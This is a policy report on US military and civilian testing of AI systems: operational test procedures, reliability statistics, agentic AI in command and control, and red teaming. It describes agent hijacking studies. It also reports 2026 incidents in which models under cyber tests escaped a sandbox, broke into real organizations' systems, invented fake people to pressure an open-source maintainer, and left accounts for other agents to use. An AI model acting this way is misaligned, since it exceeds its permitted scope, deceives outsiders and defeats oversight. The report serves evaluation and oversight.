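The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for the operational testing of AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck," and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The department's general rules on operational testing therefore apply to the headquarters model, but the manual's detailed AI procedures do not. Those procedures are still the best public guide to how military testers would probably approach the model.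 The exclusion may be temporary, since the operational test office announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policies and manuals.

The manual requires the plan to cover the model's accuracy, its safety, how well people work with it, and how testers will detect changes after troops start using it. The plan must also account for things that could push the system outside its expected limits. One of the manual's examples is hallucination, or made-up output, a problem mainly of generative models, which the manual excludes.

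The strictest rules concern data. Developers build a model with a training set and tune it with a validation set. They share a third set with the testers so both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves. It must not overlap with the others, must resemble real operations, and must include some faulty inputs and some conditions absent from training. NIST also keeps some of its test data private.

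Testers can't fully follow these rules with a commercial language model because they don't know what text its developer trained it on, so they can't prove that a test item is new to it. Under the manual, they are supposed to get access to the training data and the model's parameters through the contract. But the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that the department would rather pay for a license than own software, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A developer selling licenses is unlikely to hand over its training data. Testers can avoid much of the problem by inventing a new war with fictional units and terrain for each test.

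The manual also covers how well users understand the system. Testers should find out whether users can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time to protect the mission. In the headquarters, testers could change one of the model's summaries so that a battalion appears to have ten times its real fuel supply, then count how many officers catch the error. This count may matter more than the model's own error rate, and an automated benchmark can't provide it. A model that is wrong 5% of the time could be safer than one that is wrong 2% of the time if staff catch most of the first model's mistakes but have stopped checking the second.

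Workload is harder to measure. The manual allows physiological measurements, but DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to find out how tired or frustrated operators are.

### Developmental tests

Before any soldiers take part, developmental testers check the model against its specification. They might give it 500 old reports and count the facts that its summaries get right, omit or invent. They could then reword the reports, add typing errors and write the map coordinates in another format to see whether the summaries change.

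The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why these variations matter. An aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly with speed and altitude. Physics predicts the abrupt changes near the speed of sound, so testers know to look there. No comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model will suddenly get worse. A tiny change in input can cause a large change in output, and the weak spots may be scattered among ordinary inputs.

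The guidebook therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods. It also recommends involving testers from the start of development.

It recommends a NIST framework for assessing risks, so the military already borrows some methods from the civilian standards body. But it leaves most of the problems of generative AI to later editions, and describes the testing of such systems as "still in its infancy as a discipline." One difficulty is that people use these models for tasks the models weren't trained to do. Testers may have to find out which tasks a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the specified one.

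### Spreading the trials over different conditions

Each trial in an operational test can occupy a whole staff for half a day, so testers can't run many. They use designed experiments, which vary several conditions at once according to a plan.

Testers might vary four conditions in the headquarters test: whether the staff have the model, whether the connection is good, whether the staff are rested, and whether the enemy plants false reports. Each condition has two settings, so there are 16 combinations. If the testers run each combination once, they can compare eight trials with the model against eight without it, and both groups will contain the same mixture of the other conditions. The same 16 trials also provide an eight-against-eight comparison for each of the other three conditions.

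Changing one condition at a time would take longer. The testers would need eight trials under a standard set of conditions and eight more for each change, or 40 in all. They would also miss combined effects. Suppose the average times to issue an order, in minutes, were:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Good connection | 120 | 80 |
| Poor connection | 125 | 150 |

The model saves officers 40 minutes on a good connection but adds 25 minutes on a poor one, perhaps because they keep waiting for answers that don't arrive. The average saving of 7.5 minutes over both connections obscures this difference. An evaluator who tested only on a good connection would have recommended the model everywhere, although the right advice might be to switch it off when the connection is bad.

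Testers also need to randomize the order of the trials, or use several staffs, because people improve with practice. If every trial without the model came first, testers would attribute the staff's improvement from practice to the model.

Designed experiments are good at estimating average performance but poor at finding rare disasters. Testers try a few settings and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that this assumption fails for many machine-learning models, so designed experiments tend to make them look more predictable than they are. If the headquarters model gives a disastrous answer to one request in 10,000, a random sample of 300 requests has only a 3% chance of including such a request. Testers are more likely to find these failures if they search for them deliberately, using each result to choose the next attempt, as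 red teams do.

### How many trials are enough

The evaluators have to define failure before the test. For the headquarters, a failure might be an order with a mistake serious enough to endanger the mission. Reliability is then the proportion of orders without such a mistake.

If the true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To show a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need enough successes that a system of reliability R would be unlikely to produce them by luck:

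Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

For 90% reliability and 80% confidence, this gives ln 0.2 / ln 0.9, or 15.3, so the testers need 16 trials without a failure. The table shows other cases and the number of trials needed if the plan allows one failure.

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 16 | 29 |
| 90% | 95% | 29 | 46 |
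| 99% | 80% | 161 | 299 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |

An Army division might manage 16 exercises, but not 299. The 16-trial experiment described above would show less than the table suggests, because only eight of its trials use the model. Eight successes in eight trials would demonstrate at least 90% reliability with 57% confidence.

Small tests can also be unfair to good systems. A model that is 95% reliable exceeds the 90% requirement but has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but longer.

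Automated tests can produce large samples cheaply. A developmental tester could have the model draft 299 orders overnight. But no officers would be there to catch its mistakes or be misled by them, so the test would measure how the model performs, not how the headquarters performs with it. It makes sense to use automated tests to find out how often the draft orders are wrong, and to save the exercises with soldiers for finding out what officers do with the wrong ones.

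The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose three staffs each complete ten trials, and all 30 succeed. If the trials were independent, this would show 90% reliability with 96% confidence. But a skilled staff may succeed every time because of its own ability. If the correlation between trials by the same staff is 0.2, a standard correction divides the 30 trials by 1 + 9 × 0.2, leaving the equivalent of about 11. Confidence then falls to about 69%. Adding staffs would raise confidence more than adding trials with the same three.

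### Reaching the verdicts

After the test, the evaluators compare the results with the plan and decide whether they have enough evidence for a verdict. They often don't. DOT&E published 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, and for ten of them it had too little data for a full assessment. It considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 cases.

Some tests were inadequate because the tested system differed from the one troops received. The same could easily happen with a commercial language model, because its developer may update it every few weeks.

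When the office could reach a verdict, it was often unfavorable:

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |

The numbers are small, so the drop in effectiveness could easily be chance. The longer record is more informative. Only about half of the systems proved effective in operational testing, even after years of development. Common faults included unreliable software, poor network connections, weak defenses against cyberattack and insufficient training. A language model used in a headquarters could have all of these faults and still score very well on benchmarks.

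A system can also be partially effective, if it can perform only some missions or works only in some conditions. This would probably be a common verdict on language models. The headquarters model might be good at summarizing reports but bad at planning fuel deliveries. A list of the jobs it can do would then be more useful than a single verdict on the whole system.

Testing should continue after troops receive the system. The Department of Defense manual requires program managers to decide in advance which changes will lead to another test. Testers must also support monitoring and a way to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Practice seems uneven. When GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, respondents in three cases were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across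 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

### When the system acts on its own

The headquarters model in the example only drafts text. In June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight."

Agents work in long chains of steps, so small error rates add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, an agent completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). For a 90% chance of completing all 50, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Testing steps separately would save little work. Showing that per-step rate with 95% confidence takes about 1,420 steps without a failure, while showing the 90% rate for complete runs takes 29 runs without a failure,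 or 1,450 steps.

Real steps are rarely independent. One mistake may cause several more, so that errors cluster in a few runs and the rest are clean. An agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. So the 60% is a rough guide, and testers have to run the whole chain to learn the true figure.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how far existing test methods would work on such agents. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organizations, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

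| What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Similar cases can stand for one another | Two proposals to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | Someone adds tools or other agents after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small early differences grow |
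| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory changes its behavior while the software stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tested parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents produce plans that are sound separately but assume different troop positions |
| A person can supervise the system | Proposals arrive faster than officers can examine them |

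Memory is an especially awkward problem for the military. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent tracks ships' positions and passes this information from one watch officer to the next, along with its own guesses, which it doesn't mark as guesses. After a month, the agent may behave differently than it did when it passed the test, even though nobody has changed the software, and no rule requires another test.

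Supervision is also hard to test. If officers approve almost every proposal, the agent may be very good, or the officers may have stopped reading. Richard and colleagues suggest recording each rejection and the reason for it. Testers could also plant bad proposals, as with the false fuel figure, and count how many the officers approve.

The researchers conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control," but may support narrower ones. They propose ten, covering the first seven assumptions, and single out four kinds of evidence as the most promising:

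- Testers can define a limited role and set of conditions, and claim only that the agent works there. It might draft supply plans for one division from three named databases.
- They can judge the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer. An agent might produce a good plan after consulting a database it had no permission to use.
- Engineers can write some rules as code that checks an action before it happens. An agent then can't send an order without an officer's approval, whatever it decides to do.
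- Testers can run the same task many times and measure how much the results vary. They can then tell whether a later change in behavior is more than the usual variation.

Each approach still has weaknesses. The conditions of a war are harder to define in advance than the roads and weather in which a driverless car will operate, and the enemy will look for conditions outside the definition. Judging whole sequences takes so much labor that evaluators increasingly use other AI models as judges. But the paper cites a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

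Rules in code work best for actions a computer can recognize, such as sending a message, but nobody knows how to write a rule that blocks every unwise plan.

Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists found through personal contacts. Many of the solutions they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in a military setting. Classified programs may already have solved some of the problems, and testers often know techniques that aren't in any manual. The paper makes a good case that old test results can mislead, but it can't show how often they do.

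The department could also avoid some of the difficulties by giving agents less freedom. Engineers could erase an agent's memory every day, give it a fixed list of tools and limit it to one kind of task. The researchers point out that this would remove some of the abilities that make agents useful. For a routine job such as checking supply requests, the loss might be small, and the agent would be much easier to test.

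### Is there a published result?

No operational test result for a generative AI system appears to be public. The most likely place for one is the annual report of the operational test office, DOT&E. The latest edition has entries for older command systems, such as the Global Command and Control System, but none for Maven or for GenAI.mil, the department's main portal for generative AI. Defense One's September 2026 account of both platforms does not mention a result either. In the January 2025 exercise, clinicians searched for faults in medical chatbots, but the exercise did not establish whether a clinic worked better with them.

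GenAI.mil is absent from the report because the report covers the year to September 30, 2025, and the portal opened that December. It began with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified data, and the department plans to offer more models at all classification levels, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The portal has since added tools from OpenAI and xAI.

Maven's absence is more striking because the department started the project in 2017 and every combatant command now uses it. Defense One reported that it helped American forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran. The office may have assessed Maven in a classified report or as part of another program. The services may also have run their own tests without publishing the results.

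Maven's use in war shows that commanders find it useful and that it works in real conditions, but such use is not a substitute for a test. The number of targets struck doesn't show how many were mistakes, or how a staff without Maven would have done. Maven also combines image recognition, databases and language models, so its overall success is weak evidence that the language models helped.

The operational test office probably does not oversee most of the department's AI. The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A few months earlier, the office's oversight list had only 173 systems, including ships, missiles and trucks. One system can have several uses of AI, but the list is unlikely to cover most of the 378. The office chooses systems that are expensive, militarily important or of high interest to Congress or the department,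 and a cheap software tool may meet none of these criteria. The office has had far fewer staff since 2025 and would struggle to add many more systems.

### The assessment framework that Congress ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the defense act of December 2025, requires the secretary of defense to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI and then use it on every major AI system. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and a period after which a model must be validated again. The law does not exclude generative AI, so the framework could fill the gap left by the 2024 manual.

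| Deadline | Requirement | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team | No announcement that it exists |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose offices to lead on different uses of AI | Not yet due |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework | Not yet due |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | Not yet due |

It is unclear whether the department met the June 2026 deadline. The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each requirement, but the law does not require a public announcement. The team may therefore have been working for months. If the department hasn't set it up yet, the team will have less than six months to write the framework.

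Understaffing is a reason to doubt that the June 2027 deadline will be met. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the department's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. That office is part of the organization whose chief must lead the team.

The choice of leader is also a problem, because the law gives the job to the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, whose organization, now the Super Intelligence Office, exists largely to spread AI through the department. The required members include technology chiefs and the officials who buy equipment for the services, but not the operational test office, which Congress created so that a weapon's promoters would not be its only judges. The secretary may add that office.

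The definition of a major AI system also leaves gaps. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's other work, and is either connected to an important information system or capable of serious harm if compromised. Maven almost certainly qualifies, and GenAI.mil probably does. A targeting tool used by 50 specialists would not qualify, even if its mistakes could kill people.

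The framework must explain how the department can use other agencies' assessments of AI models to meet its requirements, which could bring the civilian and military traditions closer together. If NIST has already measured how often a model invents facts or follows hidden instructions, military testers could start from those results and focus their few exercises on the headquarters. They would still have to check that NIST tested the version soldiers will use, with the same safeguards and tools.

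## Red teaming

Red teams search for tasks on which a system fails, while benchmarks and planned trials measure how it does on tasks that testers chose in advance. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which a "red" side played the Soviet forces, but evaluators now use it for at least three practices.

| | Military cyber red team | Expert probing of a model | Crowdsourced search |
|---|---|---|---|
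| Objective | Learn whether an enemy could stop a unit's mission, and whether its defenders would notice | Learn whether a model gives dangerous help or obeys an attacker | Find failures that specialists might not think of |
| Rules of engagement | Written limits on targets, methods and dates; a few officials know about the attack and can stop it | An agreement with the developer, who may remove safeguards; attacks on simulated systems only | A short list of models and tasks, within which people may type what they like |
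| Who may take part | Teams that the NSA has certified and Cyber Command has accredited | Security researchers, or specialists such as chemists | Ordinary users, often from one profession |
| What counts as a finding | A way to take over a system, steal data or disrupt the mission | A harmful answer or action, with the input that caused it | A response that a participant judges wrong, unsafe or biased |

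### Playing the enemy

The operational test office tests a system's cybersecurity in two steps. Testers first work with the system's owners to list its weaknesses. A red team then attacks the system while typical users and their usual network defenders are at work, and evaluators record how far the attackers get, whether anyone notices and how quickly the unit recovers. The office's Cyber Assessment Program also sends red teams into the exercises of major commands, where the target is a whole headquarters. In its report for fiscal 2014, the office wrote that teams imitating attackers of only beginner or intermediate skill had shown that many military missions were at risk.

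The Government Accountability Office gave more detail in 2018, after reviewing several years of test reports on weapons in development. A two-person team got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In a third test the attackers rebooted the system, and its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal, which testers could not have learned by examining the software alone.

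The number of weaknesses in a red team's report is not a failure rate. A team that takes control of a system on its first day may stop with two findings, while a team that struggles for three weeks may list 30 minor ones. Fixing most of the weaknesses may not help much, because an attacker needs only one way in.

Language models make red teaming harder. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. The Army can let a red team attack its own servers, but a commercial model usually runs on a company's computers, which other customers may share, so the company must also agree. In its next report, DOT&E called for finding cyber weaknesses early in development, when they are cheaper to fix.

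### Hijacking an agent

An enemy might hide an instruction in a document, hoping that a model used at a headquarters will read and follow it. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. It can work because a model receives its developer's instructions and outside data as one input, and may not distinguish between them.

The NIST center now called CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. They used AgentDojo, a free set of tests from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary job, such as dealing with email, and encounters data containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds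 if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and British red teamers then developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model had looked safe because it resisted the attacks that were already known.

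The staff also tested repeated attacks, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when they repeated each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded (1 − 0.43²⁵ is almost exactly 1). So in about a fifth of the cases every attempt must have failed, while in others attacks succeeded easily. The average also gives the harmless email the same weight as the theft, which succeeded less often but would do far more damage.

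Even the 81% is only the chance that a strong attack works once the agent has read it, not the rate at which agents go wrong in use. If one document in 10,000 contained such an attack, the agent would be hijacked about once in every 12,300 documents. A real attacker might plant many more attacks than that, or none, and the study could not measure how many.

A red team's failure to find a weakness proves less than a successful attack does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success in testing sets a lower bound on what a model can do, though it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other contexts. The same reasoning applies to weaknesses. One successful hijack proves that the model is vulnerable, but a week without one may only mean that the testers needed more time.

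About a year later, the center took part in a much larger search for attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. Evaluators with little time should therefore probably start with attacks that worked on the most resistant model.

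### Asking clinicians to find faults

The Pentagon's AI office asked clinicians and health analysts to test chatbots because a security researcher may not notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) reports that a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, ran the exercise with help from the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages military health record systems. According to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025), more than 200 participants compared three popular language models. They reported over 800 possible faults.

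A hospital can't tell from the 800 findings how often a model would be wrong. If each of the 200 participants had tried 50 prompts on each of the three models, the findings would be 2.7% of 30,000 attempts. With ten prompts on each model, they would be 13%. Neither rate would apply to a normal working day, because the participants were choosing prompts to cause trouble. Several people may also have reported the same fault, and the total counts a biased phrase the same as a dangerous dose.

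Duplicate reports can, however, help estimate the total number of faults. Suppose two groups work separately and each finds 300 different faults, of which 60 are on both lists. The second group has found 60 of the first group's 300, or a fifth, so it has probably found about a fifth of all the faults. That suggests a total of about 1,500, of which the two groups together have found 540. The true total is likely to be higher, because some faults are easier to find than others and both groups will tend to find those. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

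MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* describes the program behind the exercise as a way to develop "grassroots, crowdsourced approaches" to checking AI. The department expected the exercise to produce benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). This is a sensible use of a crowd because, once doctors have agreed on the right answer to each troublesome prompt, evaluators can give the same prompts to every model and compare the error rates.

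Since then, the department has opened its generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, and Congress has ordered a framework for assessing major AI systems. Such datasets would be useful in that framework. FAS's policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to make red teaming possible before deployment and to keep a shared repository of benchmarks.

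### What a security clearance adds and costs

Red teams with clearances can copy a real enemy. They may know from intelligence reports which methods a foreign military uses and which networks it has already entered, whereas an outsider has to guess. DOT&E argues in its 2024 report that tests are more accurate when they use as much real information about threats as possible. UK AISI makes a similar case for state evaluators of AI, who can use national security information in their tests. Cleared teams can also attack the networks and weapons that troops use, while the NIST center's hijacking study had to rely on a simulated office.

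But clearances greatly reduce the number of people who can look for flaws. The hijacking contest drew over 400 participants, few of whom would have been given access to a classified system. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from repeating the work, as with the NSA's classified benchmark. By contrast, anyone who doubts the hijacking results can run similar attacks, because the NIST center published its improvements to AgentDojo. If a report is classified, even the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read about the flaw they need to fix.

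The department could avoid some of this cost by leaving the search for general attack methods to open contests and saving its cleared teams for work that depends on intelligence or real targets. The contest showed that many attacks carry over from one model or setting to another, so an open search can find weaknesses that also matter in a secret system built on a commercial model.

### When a test reaches real systems

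In 2026, some models being tested for hacking skills acted on real systems, which the tests' designers had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed such cases between July and October. The models reached those systems in different ways.

One of OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

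Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, so the models did not need to escape. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the environment, which makes the case sound more like OpenAI's than it was.

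The *Incident Report* from Britain's AISI describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, to give them what a human attacker would have. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

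The activity began on July 25, but the institute didn't detect it until July 28, when its security staff saw data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They shut everything down within about an hour. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved the company's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs. The remaining five models had no such cases in 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate was therefore 21%. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but they were not fully independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made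 the task look impossible within its intended scope.

Anthropic's own search produced a very different rate. The company first found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems in about 141,000 records of cyber tests where it thought Claude could have had internet access, or one in 47,000. That category is narrower than the institute's, and most of the tests were probably less tempting. Neither figure is much use for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

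The search also missed a set of records that contained the fourth case. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although a model may overlook in another model's behavior what it would overlook in its own. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases from testing and everyday use, such as a model working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some involved American government websites, and the company briefed the White House.

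### Rules of engagement for machines

A human red team gets written limits before it attacks anything. The British institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. On October 16, 2026, the NIST center, the NSA and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes the military habit of setting written limits beforehand. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that they are meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which the NIST center often tests.

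Several of the practices address problems that occurred in the British test:

| Problem in the British test | Advice from NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|
| Agents could reach the open internet | Allow only approved connections where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway |
| Instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders | State the task's scope, its limits and any rules of engagement |
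| Agents used accounts that others had left behind | Use new infrastructure for each task where possible, and limit communication between agents |
| Staff noticed only through general security monitoring | Monitor for unexpected activity, and build ways to stop agents quickly |

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit rules. Without the word "implicit", the British agents might not have qualified. Near misses are a separate category. The definition excludes hijacked agents because they are following the attacker's instructions, so an organization that counts only control incidents will miss the failures in the 2025 hijacking study. It is also unclear how to classify an agent that acts on a message from another agent, as could have happened in Britain.

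The British institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the update among the next steps from a May meeting of more than 400 people, held two months before the first of these disclosures.

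Under the new practices, organizations should use AI agents to red-team their controls only where an action outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems. If the Defense Department applied this rule to its cyber testing, it would have to keep agents away from many of the networks and weapons its red teams are meant to attack, or build realistic copies for the agents to test.

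## Setting a threshold and acting on the result

Neither companies nor other agencies have to act on the NIST center's evaluations, so the findings matter only when someone with money or authority decides to use them. Government buyers are the most obvious candidates.

In March 2026 the center, then called CAISI, signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, CAISI will support evaluations for USAi, the platform agencies use to try out and adopt AI models. GSA expects CAISI to provide tools, advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and help with hands-on testing "within real federal workflows." This testing resembles what military testers do, but with office workers instead of soldiers. CAISI supplies the methods but GSA makes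 the decisions, so a developer could lose federal customers after a bad result even though the result isn't binding.

GSA may end up with two advisers from the same department. Smith (2026) reported in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* that the National AI Center, another Commerce Department body, also planned to work with GSA on evaluating AI for government use.

### The production gate for weapons

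The law gives operational testers more influence. Section 2399 of Title 10 bars a major weapons program from going beyond low-rate initial production until operational testing is complete. Low-rate production makes the early batches, which provide weapons for testing and get the factory running. Computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. Before the department can approve full production, the director of the operational test office must report to the secretary of defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable.

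The secretary can, however, approve full production of a weapon that the director has judged ineffective, although Congress will know about the verdict. The early batches can also become very large. Lockheed Martin had already delivered close to 1,000 F-35 fighters when the department approved full-rate production in March 2024.

The gate doesn't apply to many programs. It covers "major defense acquisition programs," a category based mainly on cost, and Congress has excluded the middle tier of acquisition, the faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Software that the department buys through its software pathway doesn't count as a major program either, unless a senior official decides otherwise. Hegseth made this the preferred pathway for software in March 2025. The services may still run operational tests on these programs, but the programs can proceed without a report.

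A commercial AI model is unlikely to reach the gate on its own. In July 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, which is small by the standards of major weapons programs. A model also has no production line, and its supplier can serve three million people almost as easily as 300, so there is no early period of small-batch production in which to test it. A frontier model could pass through the gate as part of an aircraft or ship, but there is no public example of this.

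A major weapon can fail independent testing and still go into production. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, correctly complains that AI has no rules equivalent to those for weapons, but it overstates the weapons rules when it says a new weapon must pass independent testing before it reaches the field.

### Fielding new models within 30 days

The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 calls for the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and to treat suppliers' ability to meet this schedule as a main criterion in choosing models. It also provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In June, the president's national security memorandum added an instruction to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay, as Defense One reported.

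An operational test like the one at the division headquarters would take more than 30 days. Sixteen half-day exercises would take one staff at least eight working days, and the testers would first have to write a plan and find a division with time to spare. The supplier might release another model before they finished. In a month, the department can check a model's security and run automated benchmarks, but it will learn little about how officers work with the model.

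Few legal rules limit how quickly the department can field AI. Its 2024 manual on testing AI is policy, so the board could probably waive the manual's requirements. The assessment framework in the December 2025 defense act is legally binding, but the department has until January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems.

Fast fielding is reasonable for a model that drafts routine emails, because mistakes do little harm and users will soon notice them. It is much riskier for one that helps plan strikes. A deadline based on the model's use would account for this difference better than one counted from its release.

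### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Section 3 of the June 2026 order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability and to set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is formally designated a "covered frontier model."

The three agencies had to consult NIST, among others, while building the process. But the Federal Register text does not list NIST among those the NSA's director consults before making the determination. That list includes the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials. NIST's measurement specialists can therefore advise on the test, but they have no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set.

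It is also unclear what the NSA's director determines. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director just after a sentence about determining the threshold, so the phrase could refer to the threshold, each model's status, or both. Commentators have generally understood it to include each model's status. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that giving the director this authority places it under the secretary of defense instead of in a civilian regulatory or standards agency.

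The order then describes a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners."
- They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

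The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public release may be later. The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. Officials could use the model to look for flaws in government networks, then a power company could do the same with its own systems, and both could fix what they found before attackers got the model. A separate clearinghouse under the Treasury is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA also has to help small organizations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered models where appropriate.

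A designation by itself doesn't require a developer to make its model safer or delay its release. The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

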